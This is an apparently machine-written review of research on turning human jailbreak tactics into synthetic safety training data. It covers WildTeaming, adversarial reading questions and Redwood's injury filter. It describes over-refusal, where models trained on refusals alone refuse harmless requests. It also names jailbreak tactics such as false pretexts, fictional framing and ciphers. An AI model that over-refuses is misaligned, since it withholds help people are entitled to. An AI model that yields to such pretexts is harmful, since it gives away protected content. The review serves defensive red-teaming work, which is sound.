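# Seeding Synthetic Safety Data with Human-Discovered Attack Tactics

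## How human attack tactics become synthetic safety data

Synthetic safety data is text that a language model writes so that developers can train another model, or a filter around it, to withstand misuse. A language model is a program that continues a text, and chatbots run on such programs. Developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as help with building a weapon. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model comply with such a request anyway. Most jailbreaks use an attack tactic, which is a reusable way of disguising or framing a request. The tactic is separate from the request itself, so an attacker can use the same fictional frame for many different requests. Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system on purpose to find its failures, whether people or other models do the attacking.

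Training needs many more examples of attacks than people invent, so developers collect human attacks and have a model recombine, paraphrase or mutate them into thousands. It is an open question how much of the human invention remains in the generated attacks, and how much of the result reflects the model's own tendencies.

### Why the data has to be made

Supervised fine-tuning, the simplest kind of safety training, uses pairs of prompts and desired responses. Training adjusts the model so that each response becomes more probable after its prompt. For a harmful prompt, the desired response is usually a refusal. A model that has learned to refuse a direct request, in which the user openly states what they want, may still comply with an adversarial prompt, which is the same request after someone has applied one or more tactics to it. The training pairs therefore have to include adversarial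 prompts, which someone has to come up with.

Finding new attacks now takes experts much longer, at least for the best-defended models. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI safeguards, records a 40-fold rise in the expert time needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse between two models released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes a rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models. AISI still broke every system it tested, and many harmful requests outside biology took its experts only about 10 minutes. Expanding a set of existing attacks by computer is much faster than collecting them from people. *From Seed to Harvest* (Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) used about 12 hours of computing to expand 1,000 prompts that a crowdsourcing competition had taken months to collect.

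A model trained only on harmful prompts paired with refusals starts to over-refuse, meaning it refuses harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, trace this to the harmless wording inside harmful prompts. A request for help with a fake testimonial video also contains "can you help me" and "create a video", and the model learns to associate those phrases with refusal along with the fraud. To test this, they removed the harmful part from their training prompts. A version of Llama 3 without safety training refused fewer than 4% of the resulting prompts, but it refused all of them after fine-tuning on refusals alone.

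How well harmless prompts reduce over-refusal depends on which ones are added to the training data. When Xue and colleagues added about 22,000 ordinary instructions with helpful answers, the model still refused 96% of the questions in GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When they instead used 248 harmless prompts that they had made from the harmful ones, it refused 1%. The same change cut refusals on a benchmark designed to provoke over-refusal from almost 100% to 59%, which is still high. The model also let more harmful requests through, 8% instead of 1.4% on one test set. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) calls adding harmful-looking but harmless prompts with helpful answers the most straightforward remedy for over-refusal, and a pipeline for safety data usually has to produce such prompts as well as attacks.

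### The pipeline, with a library chatbot

Suppose that a public library runs a chatbot which recommends novels and must never reveal how one ends.

**Collecting.** A patron tells the library's chatbot that she repairs books and needs to know the events of a novel's final chapter, in order, to sort its loose pages. The chatbot tells her, and a librarian later finds the exchange in the logs. Real pipelines collect tactics from chat logs, public contests and paid exercises. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, only 38 of which relied on people. Participants ranged from crowdworkers to licensed professionals, had between thirty minutes and two weeks, and were offered fixed pay, prize money or just the chance to contribute to AI safety. Feffer and colleagues point out that the instructions limit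 which harms an exercise can find, so a library that asks its testers only about novels won't learn how its chatbot handles plays.

The seed is the human material that the pipeline starts from. The librarian can keep the patron's message unchanged, or she can separate the request (how does the novel end?) from the tactic (claim a practical task that requires the secret) and pass on only the tactic. In a large pipeline, a model separates the two.

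**Generating variants.** The generator is the model that writes new examples from the seeds. It can proliferate, which means writing many close variants of one observed attack, such as a printer checking for a misprint or an insurance assessor listing water damage, each with a different title. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) does this by having the generator summarise the strategy of an observed attack and then imitate it for a different request. The generator can also compose, which means applying several tactics to one request. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) does this with tactics from chat logs. In the library example, the generator might combine the repair story with a demand for a reply in table form.

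Some variants come out wrong. One asks about the middle of the book, another has lost its request, and a dozen are near copies of each other. A second model usually filters these out, but if it recognises only familiar attack tactics, it is likely to discard variants of a new human tactic as well.

**Attaching responses.** The library pairs each remaining attack with a refusal, ideally a useful one. For example, the chatbot can decline to describe the last chapter but explain that the page numbers will give the order. Look-alikes get real answers, so a patron who does repair books and asks which glue suits an old paperback should be told about glue. If the library instead wants a guard classifier, a separate model that flags harmful prompts or responses and can block them, it gives each example a label rather than a response.

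**Training.** The developer then fine-tunes on both kinds of example. Xue and colleagues write the quantity that training minimises as a weighted sum:

L = α · (loss on harmful prompts with refusals) + (1 − α) · (loss on harmless prompts with answers)

The loss is large when the model gives the desired response a low probability. A weight α close to 1 makes the chatbot harder to trick but also more likely to refuse the honest book repairer's request.

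### Four kinds of seed

Pipelines differ most in how much of the human attack reaches the generator.

| Kind of seed | The library's version | What the generator has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Whole prompt | The book repairer's message, word for word | New titles and surface details |
| Described tactic | "Claim a practical task that requires the secret" | The persona, the story and all the wording |
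| Category | "False pretexts" | The tactic itself, and everything in the row above |
| General lesson | "Judge a request by what the answer would give away" | The attacks from start to finish, including which kinds to write |

Seeding the generator with a whole prompt preserves every detail, but the generator may then stay too close to it and produce many prompts that all feature a book repairer. If the seed is only a category, the generator has more freedom but fills in the details with pretexts it already tends to produce. Pipelines can also combine different kinds of seed. Quaye and colleagues, for example, gave their generators a human prompt together with a named strategy.

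Descriptions have a weakness too, because whoever writes one has to know why the attack worked. The chatbot may have given way mostly because the patron asked for events in order and never used the word "ending", rather than because of the repair story. If so, a librarian who writes down "pretends to have a job with books" leaves out the part that mattered, and it may not appear in any of the variants.

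### A limit on what a description can pass on

The data processing inequality, a textbook theorem in information theory, describes this loss precisely. The argument below is reasoning from that theorem, not an experimental finding about safety data.

Call the human prompt S, the description D and the generator's output X. The mutual information I(S;X) measures, in bits, how much knowing X reduces one's uncertainty about S. If the generator sees only D, and has no other connection with S, then

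I(S;X) ≤ I(S;D).

In words, the output cannot reveal more about the human prompt than the description did. The proof takes two lines. The information that D and X together carry about S can be split in two ways:

I(S;D) + I(S;X|D) = I(S;X) + I(S;D|X).

The term I(S;X|D) is the information X adds about S once D is known. It is zero because the generator's only information about S came from D. The last term, I(S;D|X), cannot be negative, so I(S;X) cannot exceed I(S;D).

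If the patron was equally likely to come up with any of eight pretexts, knowing which one she chose is worth 3 bits. A description that fits four of the eight conveys 1 bit, so the output can carry at most 1 bit about her choice, however many thousand variants the generator writes. The generator may well produce her pretext if it tries all four, but only if it could think of that pretext unaided, and nothing in the output will distinguish hers from the others. When the seed is the whole prompt, D equals S and the inequality rules nothing out, so any loss comes from the generator or the filter.

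The bound fails if the generator's own training data included S. If G is what the generator learned in that training, the ceiling rises to I(S;D) + I(S;G|D), where the second term is the information G provides about the human prompt beyond the description. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) derives a term of the same form for models that train on generated data with the help of an outside signal, such as a program that checks answers. A filter that compares variants with the original human prompts would also raise the ceiling.

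The generator could realistically have seen an attack during training, because jailbreaks circulate widely. *SoK* (2025) presents a public collection of 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources. If the patron had posted her trick on a forum and the generator had trained on that forum, the words "false pretexts" might be enough for the generator to reproduce it. An experiment on whether descriptions transmit human tactics therefore needs attacks newer than the generator's training data.

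The variants can still be useful, because the inequality concerns only what they reveal about S, and a model can learn a good deal from examples that reveal nothing new about S. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that classical information theory misjudges such cases because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Their example is AlphaZero, which reached superhuman play from the rules of a game and no human data. Similarly, a thousand worked-out pretexts could teach the library's chatbot something it would not learn from a one-line description.

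### Two meanings of preserving novelty

"Preserving human novelty" can mean that the human tactics are still present in a pipeline's output. Reading the output settles this by showing whether a tactic such as the practical-task pretext appears among the generated prompts in a form that would still work. The phrase can also mean that a model trained on the output withstands new attacks that people write against the trained system.

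Keeping the patron's tactic in the generated data is neither sufficient nor necessary for the chatbot to learn to resist it. The generated prompts might all contain the repair pretext while the chatbot learns only to be wary of the word "repair". If the tactic vanished from the data, the chatbot might still learn from the other examples to ask what an answer would give away, which would also stop the patron.

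Checking whether a defense works is slow because it requires human testers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on guard classifiers, describes one way to do it. Participants get access to the defended model and eight harmful target queries, and try to develop a strategy that draws detailed answers to all eight. A model grades the answers against rubrics based on what an unguarded model would have written. Many studies use quicker tests, such as held-out prompts from the same generator or, in the case of Peng and colleagues, unseen variants of known attacks. Good results on these tests are encouraging, but they don't show whether the defense would hold against a new kind of attack devised by a person.

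### The usual measures

Papers on this topic often report four numbers. Suppose the library's generator writes eight prompts, two for each of four novels. Six use the practical-task pretext, two each with a bookbinder, a printer and an insurance assessor, and the other two put the request inside a story. Two of the eight prompts, each about a different novel, get the chatbot to reveal the ending.

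**Attack success rate** is the share of attacks, or of targeted requests, that draw the unwanted response. Here it is 2 in 8, or 25%, counting by attack, and 2 in 4, or 50%, counting by novel. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) note in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published rates reflect goals met, despite the name, and that repetition inflates them. An attack that works with probability p succeeds at least once in K tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. If p is 1% and K is 392, the number of tries in one study they examine, that probability is 98%. Judging errors can also distort the rate. In another of their examples, two systems both give way half the time, but a judge that is 80% accurate on each reports 60% for one and 46% for the other. Even a flawless success rate would not measure novelty, since a generator can score well by repeating one tactic that works.

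**Embedding similarity** measures how close two texts are. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and the similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, with 1 meaning they point the same way. *WildTeaming at Scale* treats two attacks as different when their similarity is below 0.75. New wording can push a pair below such a threshold even when the tactic is the same, so the bookbinder and the insurance assessor might well count as different attacks.

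A **cluster count** is the number of groups a program forms when it puts similar texts together. If the three professions are far enough apart, the eight prompts form four clusters of two, although a reader would find only two tactics. The count depends on the cutoff and the embedding model.

**Shannon entropy** measures how evenly items spread over a set of labels. If p is the share of items with a given label, the entropy is H = −Σ p log₂ p. If the prompts are labeled by cluster, four clusters of equal size give 2 bits. If the same prompts are labeled by tactic, the two tactics have shares of 6/8 and 2/8 and give 0.81 bits. The result therefore depends on what the labels stand for. Quaye and colleagues, for instance, computed entropy over the place names in their prompts, which measures geographic range but not the variety of tactics.

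The measures can also give different results on real data. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacking model three times with success as its only reward. The average embedding distance between attacks on the same target shrank by 37% to 39% in all three runs, but the entropy of the tactic labels fell clearly in only one. Some of the shrinkage may come from length, because the trained attacker wrote longer prompts, and longer prompts looked more alike even before training. Among prompts of similar length, the distance shrank by 28% to 32%. Tava also counted near-duplicates, using a similarity cutoff of 0.95, but warns that this can miss paraphrases of a single template.

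Entropy also gives little weight to rare new tactics. If 999 of a thousand prompts use one tactic and the last uses a tactic that nobody has seen before, the entropy is about 0.01 bits, compared with zero if all thousand used the same tactic.

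## Early tests in reading comprehension and injury detection

Researchers tested the idea on simpler tasks before they applied it to jailbreaks. In reading comprehension, a model is given a passage and a question and must mark the words that answer it. People attack the model with trick questions, which another person can answer but the model gets wrong. In *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation*, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) used about 30,000 human trick questions to generate hundreds of thousands of synthetic ones, trained a model on them, and paid new people to attack it. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried a related method on a filter that detects injuries in fiction, but it helped less.

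### The human questions and how F1 scores an answer

The trick questions came from a dataset named AdversarialQA. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes how crowdworkers wrote them. A worker read a Wikipedia passage, wrote a question and marked the right answer. A model tried to answer the same question, and if its answer differed enough from the worker's, the question counted as fooling it. The dataset has a subset of questions for each of three models of increasing strength, BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa. The passages came from SQuAD, an older dataset with 87,599 training questions that people wrote without trying to fool a model.

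F1 measures how far two answers overlap in their words. One question that fooled a model trained only on SQuAD asked about the subsidiary where Leonard Goldenson had once worked. The correct answer was "United Paramount Theatres", but the model chose the former parent company, "Paramount Pictures". Precision is the share of the model's words that appear in the correct answer, here 1 in 2. Recall is the share of the correct answer's words that the model found, here 1 in 3. F1 combines them:

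F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This gives 0.4, which papers usually write as 40. A model's score on a dataset is the average over all questions. The example shows a weakness of the measure, because the model named the wrong company and still scored 40.

### From a passage to a trick question

The pipeline first chooses a passage from SQuAD or elsewhere in Wikipedia. One passage is about the Master, a character in the television series *Doctor Who*, and names several actors who played the part.

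A model then chooses an answer within the passage, such as "Derek Jacobi". Bartolo and colleagues trained this model on answers that people had picked, which included long clauses as well as names and dates. They also tried a standard program that marks names, dates and the like. A reading model trained on 87,000 questions from either method scored 45.6 F1 on the BERT subset when the answer-choosing model had picked the answers, and 36.0 when the standard program had. So part of what people contributed was their choice of what to ask about.

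Next, the generator, a BART language model fine-tuned on human questions, wrote a question to fit the passage and the answer. The seeds were therefore whole human questions, used as training data rather than included in a prompt. The team trained the generator on AdversarialQA and only 10,000 SQuAD questions, so that most passages would be new to it and it couldn't reproduce questions from memory.

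The last step was to filter or relabel the questions. Six reading models, trained from different random starting points, answered each one. If at least five gave the intended answer, the question stayed as it was. If fewer did but at least two models agreed on an answer, that answer became the new label. The team discarded the rest. Keeping only the questions that all six models answered as intended removed more than half of the set and gave a score of 54.6 F1 on the BERT subset, compared with 57.6 with relabelling. A good trick question will fool some of the six models, so requiring all six to answer as intended removes working attacks along with broken ones.

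The generator's questions varied with its training data. For the *Doctor Who* passage, a version trained only on SQuAD generated a question about who portrayed the Master in a particular episode, worded much like the passage. A version trained on AdversarialQA generated a question about which of two actors had played the part first, which requires the reader to work out the order. A version trained only on the questions that had fooled BiDAF generated one about who replaced John Simm as the Tenth Doctor. That question confuses two characters and "Derek Jacobi" doesn't answer it, though it looks like a trick question.

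The researchers checked 30 questions from each version by hand. The share of valid questions was 90% for the generator trained only on SQuAD, 70% to 77% for those trained only on adversarial questions, and 93.3% for the one trained on both. The difference between 90% and 93.3% is a single question, which is too small to be meaningful. The drop for adversarial questions is less likely to be chance, because it appeared in all four versions trained on them alone. Most of the failures resembled the one about Simm, where the generator imitated the style of a trick question but not the reasoning behind it, and so wrote a fluent question that didn't match the intended answer.

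Broken questions did surprisingly little harm on the hardest test, the RoBERTa subset. When the team trained reading models on equal amounts of unfiltered output from each generator, the generator trained only on AdversarialQA produced the best score on that subset, 33.3 F1, compared with 28.8 for the generator trained on both kinds of question and 22.3 for the one trained only on SQuAD. Training the generator on both kinds worked best on the two easier subsets and on SQuAD itself.

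Changing the decoding method affected the reading model's score less than changing the human questions used to build the generator. A decoding method is a rule for picking words from the probabilities that the generator assigns, and some rules favour variety. Across 13 decoding settings, the reading model trained on the generated questions scored between 40.1 and 42.4 F1 on the BERT subset. On the RoBERTa subset, its score varied by about 5 points, while changing the human questions moved it by 11. The experiment did not measure how varied the generated questions were.

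### Synthetic, human and mixed training data

Bartolo and colleagues compared training sets on all three subsets of AdversarialQA. The F1 scores were:

| Training data for the reading model | BiDAF subset | BERT subset | RoBERTa subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, SQuAD only | 64.3 | 43.5 | 26.7 |
| Human, SQuAD and AdversarialQA | 72.2 | 65.3 | 54.2 |
| Synthetic only, unfiltered | 58.8 | 44.1 | 28.8 |
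| Synthetic only, filtered, relabelled and larger | 70.0 | 58.7 | 45.9 |
| Synthetic first, then human | 76.0 | 68.3 | 58.0 |

The last row is an average over six training runs. In the matching runs without synthetic data, the human questions scored 73.9, 64.8 and 53.1.

Models trained on unfiltered synthetic questions scored 21.2 F1 lower on the BERT subset than models trained on human data that included AdversarialQA, and barely higher than models trained on ordinary SQuAD questions. Filtering and relabelling the synthetic questions, and using more of them, cut the gap to 6.6 F1. Much of the improvement came from the larger volume, since training on a sample of 15,000 questions from the same filtered set gave only 43.4 F1, compared with 58.7 for all 380,785.

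Synthetic and human data together beat human data alone, but synthetic data alone did not. The best models trained first on the synthetic questions (314,811 in the main version) and then on the human ones. This raised the score on AdversarialQA by 3.7 F1. Scores also rose on nine of the twelve datasets in MRQA, a collection of reading tests that includes SQuAD, with the largest gain, 8.8 F1, on a dataset of search-engine results. But the version that trained on a further 1.5 million synthetic questions lost about 5 F1 on another dataset, TriviaQA.

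Collecting more human questions of the same kind might not have helped as much. When the team varied the number of human trick questions, the benefit had mostly levelled off by 5,000 or 6,000, and going from 8,000 to 10,000 added just 0.5 F1. The synthetic questions may have helped, even if they contained no new tricks, because they covered more passages. The generator learned from questions about 2,596 passages and could then apply the same tricks to all 18,891 in SQuAD's training set.

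### Testing with new attackers

All of these scores use questions that people had written against older models. Bartolo and colleagues used Dynabench, an online platform where people question a live model, to test whether the new model was harder to fool. They randomly assigned each crowdworker to one of four models without revealing which. Each worker had to ask five questions and could ask up to 50, earning 20 cents per question and a 50-cent bonus for each one that fooled the model. An expert checked the apparent successes. The researchers averaged the workers' individual success rates so that a few prolific workers could not dominate the result.

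Workers fooled the model trained only on human data 17.6% of the time and the model first trained on synthetic questions 8.8% of the time. Each rate is based on about 800 questions, from 40 workers for one model and 32 for the other.

The model with the extra 1.5 million synthetic questions did worse here, at 12.3% against 8.8%, although it had equalled or beaten the model without them on most of the fixed tests. With only about 30 workers per model, the gap could be chance. Still, nothing in the fixed-test results suggested that the extra data might make the model easier to fool.

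Fresh human attacks, which people write against the trained system, are a harder test than held-out synthetic questions, which share the generator's gaps. If the generator almost never produces questions that require subtraction, they will be missing from both the training set and the test, and a model that cannot subtract can still score well. Any odd phrasing that the generator often uses will also appear in both, which makes the test easier still. People use tricks that the generator does not produce, and they can change their approach when they see the model's answer.

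Kiela and colleagues give a more general reason for using live attackers. A model that interacts with people in a critical system must handle the worst case, and its average performance on a fixed dataset is little evidence that it can. Random assignment also makes it unlikely that one model looks better only because it faced weaker attackers.

However, the 8.8% figure comes from fairly casual attackers, who spent about two minutes on each question. Kiela and colleagues expect expert linguists to fool models much more often than crowdworkers do. Developers of deployed filters later hired skilled red teamers for similar tests.

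A generator can also help people write attacks. Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021), in *Models in the Loop*, gave crowdworkers a model that suggested questions, which they could accept, edit or reject. Workers became over 30% faster and fooled the target model more than five times as often. A person judges each question before it enters the dataset, whereas the earlier pipeline used six models for this.

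### Injuries in fan fiction

Ziegler and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tried to build a filter that almost never fails, using a deliberately simple task. A story-writing model takes three sentences of fan fiction and adds a fourth, which must not introduce or worsen an injury. A guard classifier scores each new sentence, and the system generates more until the classifier accepts one. Injury stood in for the kind of catastrophe that a more powerful system might cause.

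Contractors first attacked the classifier by hand. They wrote short passages containing an injury that it would miss, and could watch its score change as they edited. This produced 1,492 training examples. GPT-3 then paraphrased these attacks, a form of proliferation from a whole prompt, with instructions to change names and details but keep the key events. The team discarded every paraphrase that the classifier classified as injurious, which left 12,514. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (Filan, 2022), Ziegler explained that they used this approach because people can check whether a text contains an injury much faster than they can write one that fools the classifier.

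Many of the paraphrases lost the injury. Human labelers found an injury in 46% of the handwritten examples but only 21% of the paraphrases. Some of the drop came from selecting paraphrases that passed the classifier, since a paraphrase without an injury passes easily. Still, the paraphrases supplied roughly 2,600 confirmed injuries, nearly four times as many as the originals.

For the third attack, contractors rewrote existing violent passages with a tool. The tool highlighted the words that most affected the classifier and offered replacements, ranked by how far each would lower the score. This added 4,904 examples. In an informal trial, one contractor found a failure every 20 minutes with the tool and one in three and a half hours without it. The advantage was much smaller in the wider tests, where contractors took 13 minutes with the tool and 20 without it to fool a classifier that had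 not trained on any attacks.

Filan wondered whether starting from existing passages would narrow the range of attacks. Kiela and colleagues had seen the opposite with a model that judges whether reviews are positive or negative. Workers who edited a real review to fool the model wrote more varied sentences than those who started from scratch.

Ziegler and colleagues also tried to replace the human attacker with a language model, which they trained to write passages on which two classifiers disagreed, since at least one of them had to be wrong. The passages were often harmless ones that a classifier had flagged by mistake, and they lacked variety. Tava later measured a similar loss of variety in an attacker trained for success.

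To measure the effect of the attacks, the team trained four classifiers on 166,210 examples each. The first used only ordinary stories, and each of the others added one more type of attack. Contractors took about twice as long to fool the final classifier as the first, 26 minutes instead of 13 with the tool and 44 instead of 20 without it. The final classifier also resisted attacks that people had aimed at the earlier ones. The paraphrases' contribution is less clear, because every classifier trained on them was also trained on the human originals, and none was trained on an equal number of additional human attacks instead. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a paraphrase is worth nearly as much as a new attack or only a small fraction of one.

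On ordinary stories, training on attacks made no measurable difference. Each of the four classifiers missed 2 or 3 of the 2,447 injuries in the test set. Even without training on attacks, a very strict threshold cut the share of injurious sentences from 2.4% to about 0.003%, which left little room to improve.

The classifier also still missed some blatant injuries. The contractors mostly found indirect ones. In one passage, two characters agree that a text message about the weather will mean that one of them has wounded a man, and the next sentence is a message about snow. But one of the researchers, using the tool, took about an hour to find a passage that the classifier let through even though a character's heart explodes and he dies. Ziegler told Filan that the contractors had relied on a handful of strategies, and called the results "a little bit disappointing". Paraphrasing could not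 have fixed this, because GPT-3 had instructions to keep the events of each passage and change only the details.

### Differences from refusal training

Checking the generated data was easier in both projects than it is for jailbreaks. A reading question has one correct answer, written in the passage, and Redwood's labelers worked from a detailed definition of injury. Building refusal data requires judging whether a request is harmful and whether a response would give real help, and people disagree about both. If six models label a disguised request harmless, the disguise may have worked on all six.

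In refusal training, a model could also learn the shortcut of refusing anything that sounds like the generator, because refusal is the right response to every attack in the dataset. Harmless prompts from the same generator make this shortcut less useful. Detecting that a question sounds synthetic wouldn't help a reading model, since each trick question needs its own answer. The injury classifier, however, may have had a similar shortcut. Labelers found injuries in 62% of the tool-assisted rewrites but only 10% of the ordinary training passages, so awkwardly edited prose was itself a sign of injury. Contractors may have needed some of the extra minutes because the classifier had learned to flag such prose rather than to recognize injuries better.

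The final thresholds in the story task rejected about 30% of ordinary passages, yet readers liked the filtered stories almost as much as unfiltered ones, because a story can continue in many acceptable ways. Ziegler agreed with Filan that quality would probably fall more on a task with fewer acceptable responses. For example, a chatbot that refused 30% of honest questions would be useless, since the person asking usually needs the answer to that question.

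The generators have changed as well. BART needed thousands of human examples before it could write trick questions, and its questions and answers often didn't match, so its error rate is a poor guide to that of a current model. But because BART couldn't write trick questions beforehand, researchers could attribute the change in its questions after training on AdversarialQA to the human data. They can't draw the same conclusion about a current generator, which may have already learned the tactic in its own training.

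## How WildTeaming mines and combines tactics from chat logs

In the reading and injury projects, researchers paid people to attack a model. *WildTeaming at Scale*, by Liwei Jiang and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, instead uses messages from people who were using chatbots for their own purposes and hadn't been asked to look for weaknesses. The method, WildTeaming, turns these messages into short descriptions of tactics, which a generator then combines into new attacks. The researchers used it to attack existing models and to build WildJailbreak, a training set that includes 82,728 harmful adversarial prompts.

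### Mining the logs

Jiang and colleagues began with LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, two public collections of conversations between users and chatbots. They kept only single-turn conversations (one user message and one reply) in which OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged either the message or the reply as harmful. A flagged reply was enough because the tool sometimes misses a well-disguised harmful message.

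The team then tried to remove direct requests, meaning prompts that use no tactic. They sent each remaining prompt to Tulu2-7B, a small model with only light safety training, and used the classifier Llama Guard to judge the reply. They kept only the prompts that drew harmful replies, assuming that direct requests would usually fail to do so. This left 16,854 prompts.

The researchers read about 200 of the prompts and wrote definitions for 35 tactics. For each prompt, GPT-4 then wrote out the underlying direct request, listed every tactic the user had added, and quoted the words in which each one appeared. It could choose from the 35 tactics or define a new one if none of them was similar. This produced 105,438 tactic mentions, about six per prompt.

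Many mentions described the same tactic, often under very different names, so the team grouped them by the embedding similarity of their definitions, with a threshold of 0.75. This gave 5,688 clusters, including some tactics the researchers had not seen documented before, such as cloaking harm in humor.

It is hard to know how many distinct tactics those clusters represent. The two logs separately yielded 2,526 and 3,903 clusters, which adds up to 6,429, so only about 740 seem to have appeared in both. Each log may capture a small part of what users try, or the clustering may be so fine that it separates tactics whose definitions differ only slightly.

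There is some evidence for the second explanation. Jiang and colleagues list the 15 most common tactics, led by fictional scenarios (15.5%) and assigned personalities (8.8%), and their shares add up to 77%. But their appendix describes the 20 largest clusters as only a small fraction of all tactics. Both can be true if each of the 15 names covers many clusters. The clustering also makes the opposite mistake of grouping different tactics together. One cluster consists mostly of prompts that cast the model as a character without rules, but it also contains a definition about threatening the model. A person sorting the same mentions by hand would probably find far fewer than 5,688 tactics.

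The researchers also compared the chat logs with older collections. In three public safety training sets, samples of 500 prompts contained only 66 to 84 clusters each, with about two tactics per prompt, so models trained on those sets got little practice with disguised requests. The totals don't show whether the logs are more varied than a collection of well-known human jailbreak templates, which contained 510 clusters in 666 prompts. The logs contained 11 times as many clusters in 25 times as many prompts, but new clusters become rarer as any collection grows.

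### What the filters exclude

| Step | Keeps | Excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Single-turn conversations | One message and its reply | Attacks that build up over several messages |
| Moderation flag | Exchanges in which the tool recognises harm | Attacks where the message and the reply both look harmless to the tool |
| Harmful reply from Tulu2-7B | Prompts that work on a small, weakly defended model | Requests that it refuses, and attacks that it cannot follow |
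| Extraction by GPT-4 | Tactics that GPT-4 notices and can describe | Anything that made a prompt work without GPT-4 noticing |

The third filter also lets some direct requests through, because a lightly trained model complies with many of them. Two of the 35 hand-written tactics are asking politely and asking for something unusual. Neither disguises the request much, and the prompts behind them may have worked only because Tulu2-7B complied so readily.

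Expert attacks would often fail these filters. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) uses 28 jailbreaks, most of them by experienced red teamers attacking deployed safeguards. In 19 of the 28, a cipher hides both the request and the reply. A moderation tool would probably not flag an exchange in cipher, and a model as small as Tulu2-7B could rarely take part in one. A search like WildTeaming's would therefore miss most of these jailbreaks, even if the logs contained the same tactics. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their two sources may not reflect everything that real users try.

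### Combining the tactics

To build an attack, the team draws a random set of tactics and has a generator rewrite a direct request with them. If T is the whole pool of tactics, P the direct request and M the generator, the two steps are:

Tᵢ = {t₁, …, tₙ} ~ T

Aᵢ ~ M( · | P; Tᵢ)

The symbol ~ means "drawn at random from". In the second line, the adversarial prompt Aᵢ is drawn from the texts the generator might write given P and Tᵢ, so the same request and tactics can produce a different attack each time.

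WildTeaming used Mixtral 8x7B as the generator in the attack experiments, and both Mixtral and GPT-4 for the training data. The generator receives the definition of each sampled tactic and sometimes a few excerpts from users' prompts. It is instructed to use as many of the tactics as fit together, and is allowed to add tactics not on the list. A finished prompt may therefore lack a sampled tactic, or contain one that came from the generator rather than from a user.

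At this point, little of the original user's wording is left beyond an occasional excerpt. The user's contribution survives mainly as GPT-4's description of a tactic. For the training data, GPT-4 also wrote the direct requests, working from 13 risk categories with five hand-picked examples each.

Two classifiers then check each attack. The off-topic classifier looks for rewrites that contradict the original request. The low-risk classifier looks for rewrites that have hidden the harmful part so thoroughly that a reply would no longer supply it. The team keeps an attack only if it passes both:

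keep(Aᵢ) = 1 if off-topic(Aᵢ) = false and low-risk(Aᵢ) = false, and 0 otherwise

If an attack fails, the team samples new tactics and tries again.

The low-risk classifier is a weak point. Jiang and colleagues trained it on about 16,000 prompts labeled by GPT-4 and compared it with human judgments on 3,091 others. It matched those judgments on 90% of direct requests but only 81% of adversarial prompts. A prompt that hides a harmful request very well looks much like one that no longer contains it, so the classifier may have discarded some of the best-disguised prompts.

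### Finding several different attacks

The researchers tested WildTeaming on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark for jailbreaks, and compared it with three automated methods. PAIR uses a model to propose an attack and revise it based on the target model's reply. AutoDAN starts from human-written jailbreaks and mutates them with a genetic algorithm. GCG uses the target model's gradients to find a string of characters, often gibberish, that makes a harmful reply more likely.

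WildTeaming and PAIR had similar attack success rates when counted by request. Across the six targets, WildTeaming's rates ranged from 79.9% to 98.1% and PAIR's from 78.6% to 97.5%. PAIR's rate was slightly higher on two targets.

To measure variety as well, Jiang and colleagues gave each method 30 attempts per request and counted distinct successes. ASR@i is the share of requests for which the method found at least i distinct successful attacks. The final score is the average for i from 1 to 5:

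score = (ASR@1 + ASR@2 + ASR@3 + ASR@4 + ASR@5) / 5

Suppose a method finds five distinct attacks for one request, three for a second, one for a third and none for a fourth. ASR@1 is then 75%, ASR@2 and ASR@3 are 50%, and ASR@4 and ASR@5 are 25%, which average to a score of 45%. Dividing the nine attacks found by the 20 possible gives the same result. A score of 100% would mean five distinct attacks for every request, so each 20 points correspond to one attack per request on average.

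| Target model | WildTeaming | PAIR | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 88.1 | 59.5 | 19.4 |
| Tulu2-DPO-7B | 87.8 | 62.1 | 20.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 89.2 | 65.0 | 19.9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 87.2 | 61.8 | 20.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.8 | 61.2 | not applicable |
| GPT-4 | 60.1 | 44.9 | not applicable |

On Vicuna-7B, WildTeaming found about 4.4 distinct attacks per request and PAIR found about 3.0. AutoDAN's scores were all close to 20, which means it found one attack for nearly every request but almost never a second. AutoDAN needs the target model's word probabilities, so the team could not run it on the two OpenAI models. They left GCG out of this test because generating 30 attacks for a single request would have taken about 15 hours.

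The size of WildTeaming's lead depends on the similarity cutoff for counting attacks as distinct, which was 0.75. Among the first five successes for a request, the average similarity was 0.72 to 0.73 for WildTeaming and 0.79 to 0.80 for PAIR, so the cutoff fell between them. With a much higher cutoff, most of PAIR's successes would also have counted as distinct, and the gap would probably have been smaller. WildTeaming's attacks were still less similar on average, regardless of the cutoff.

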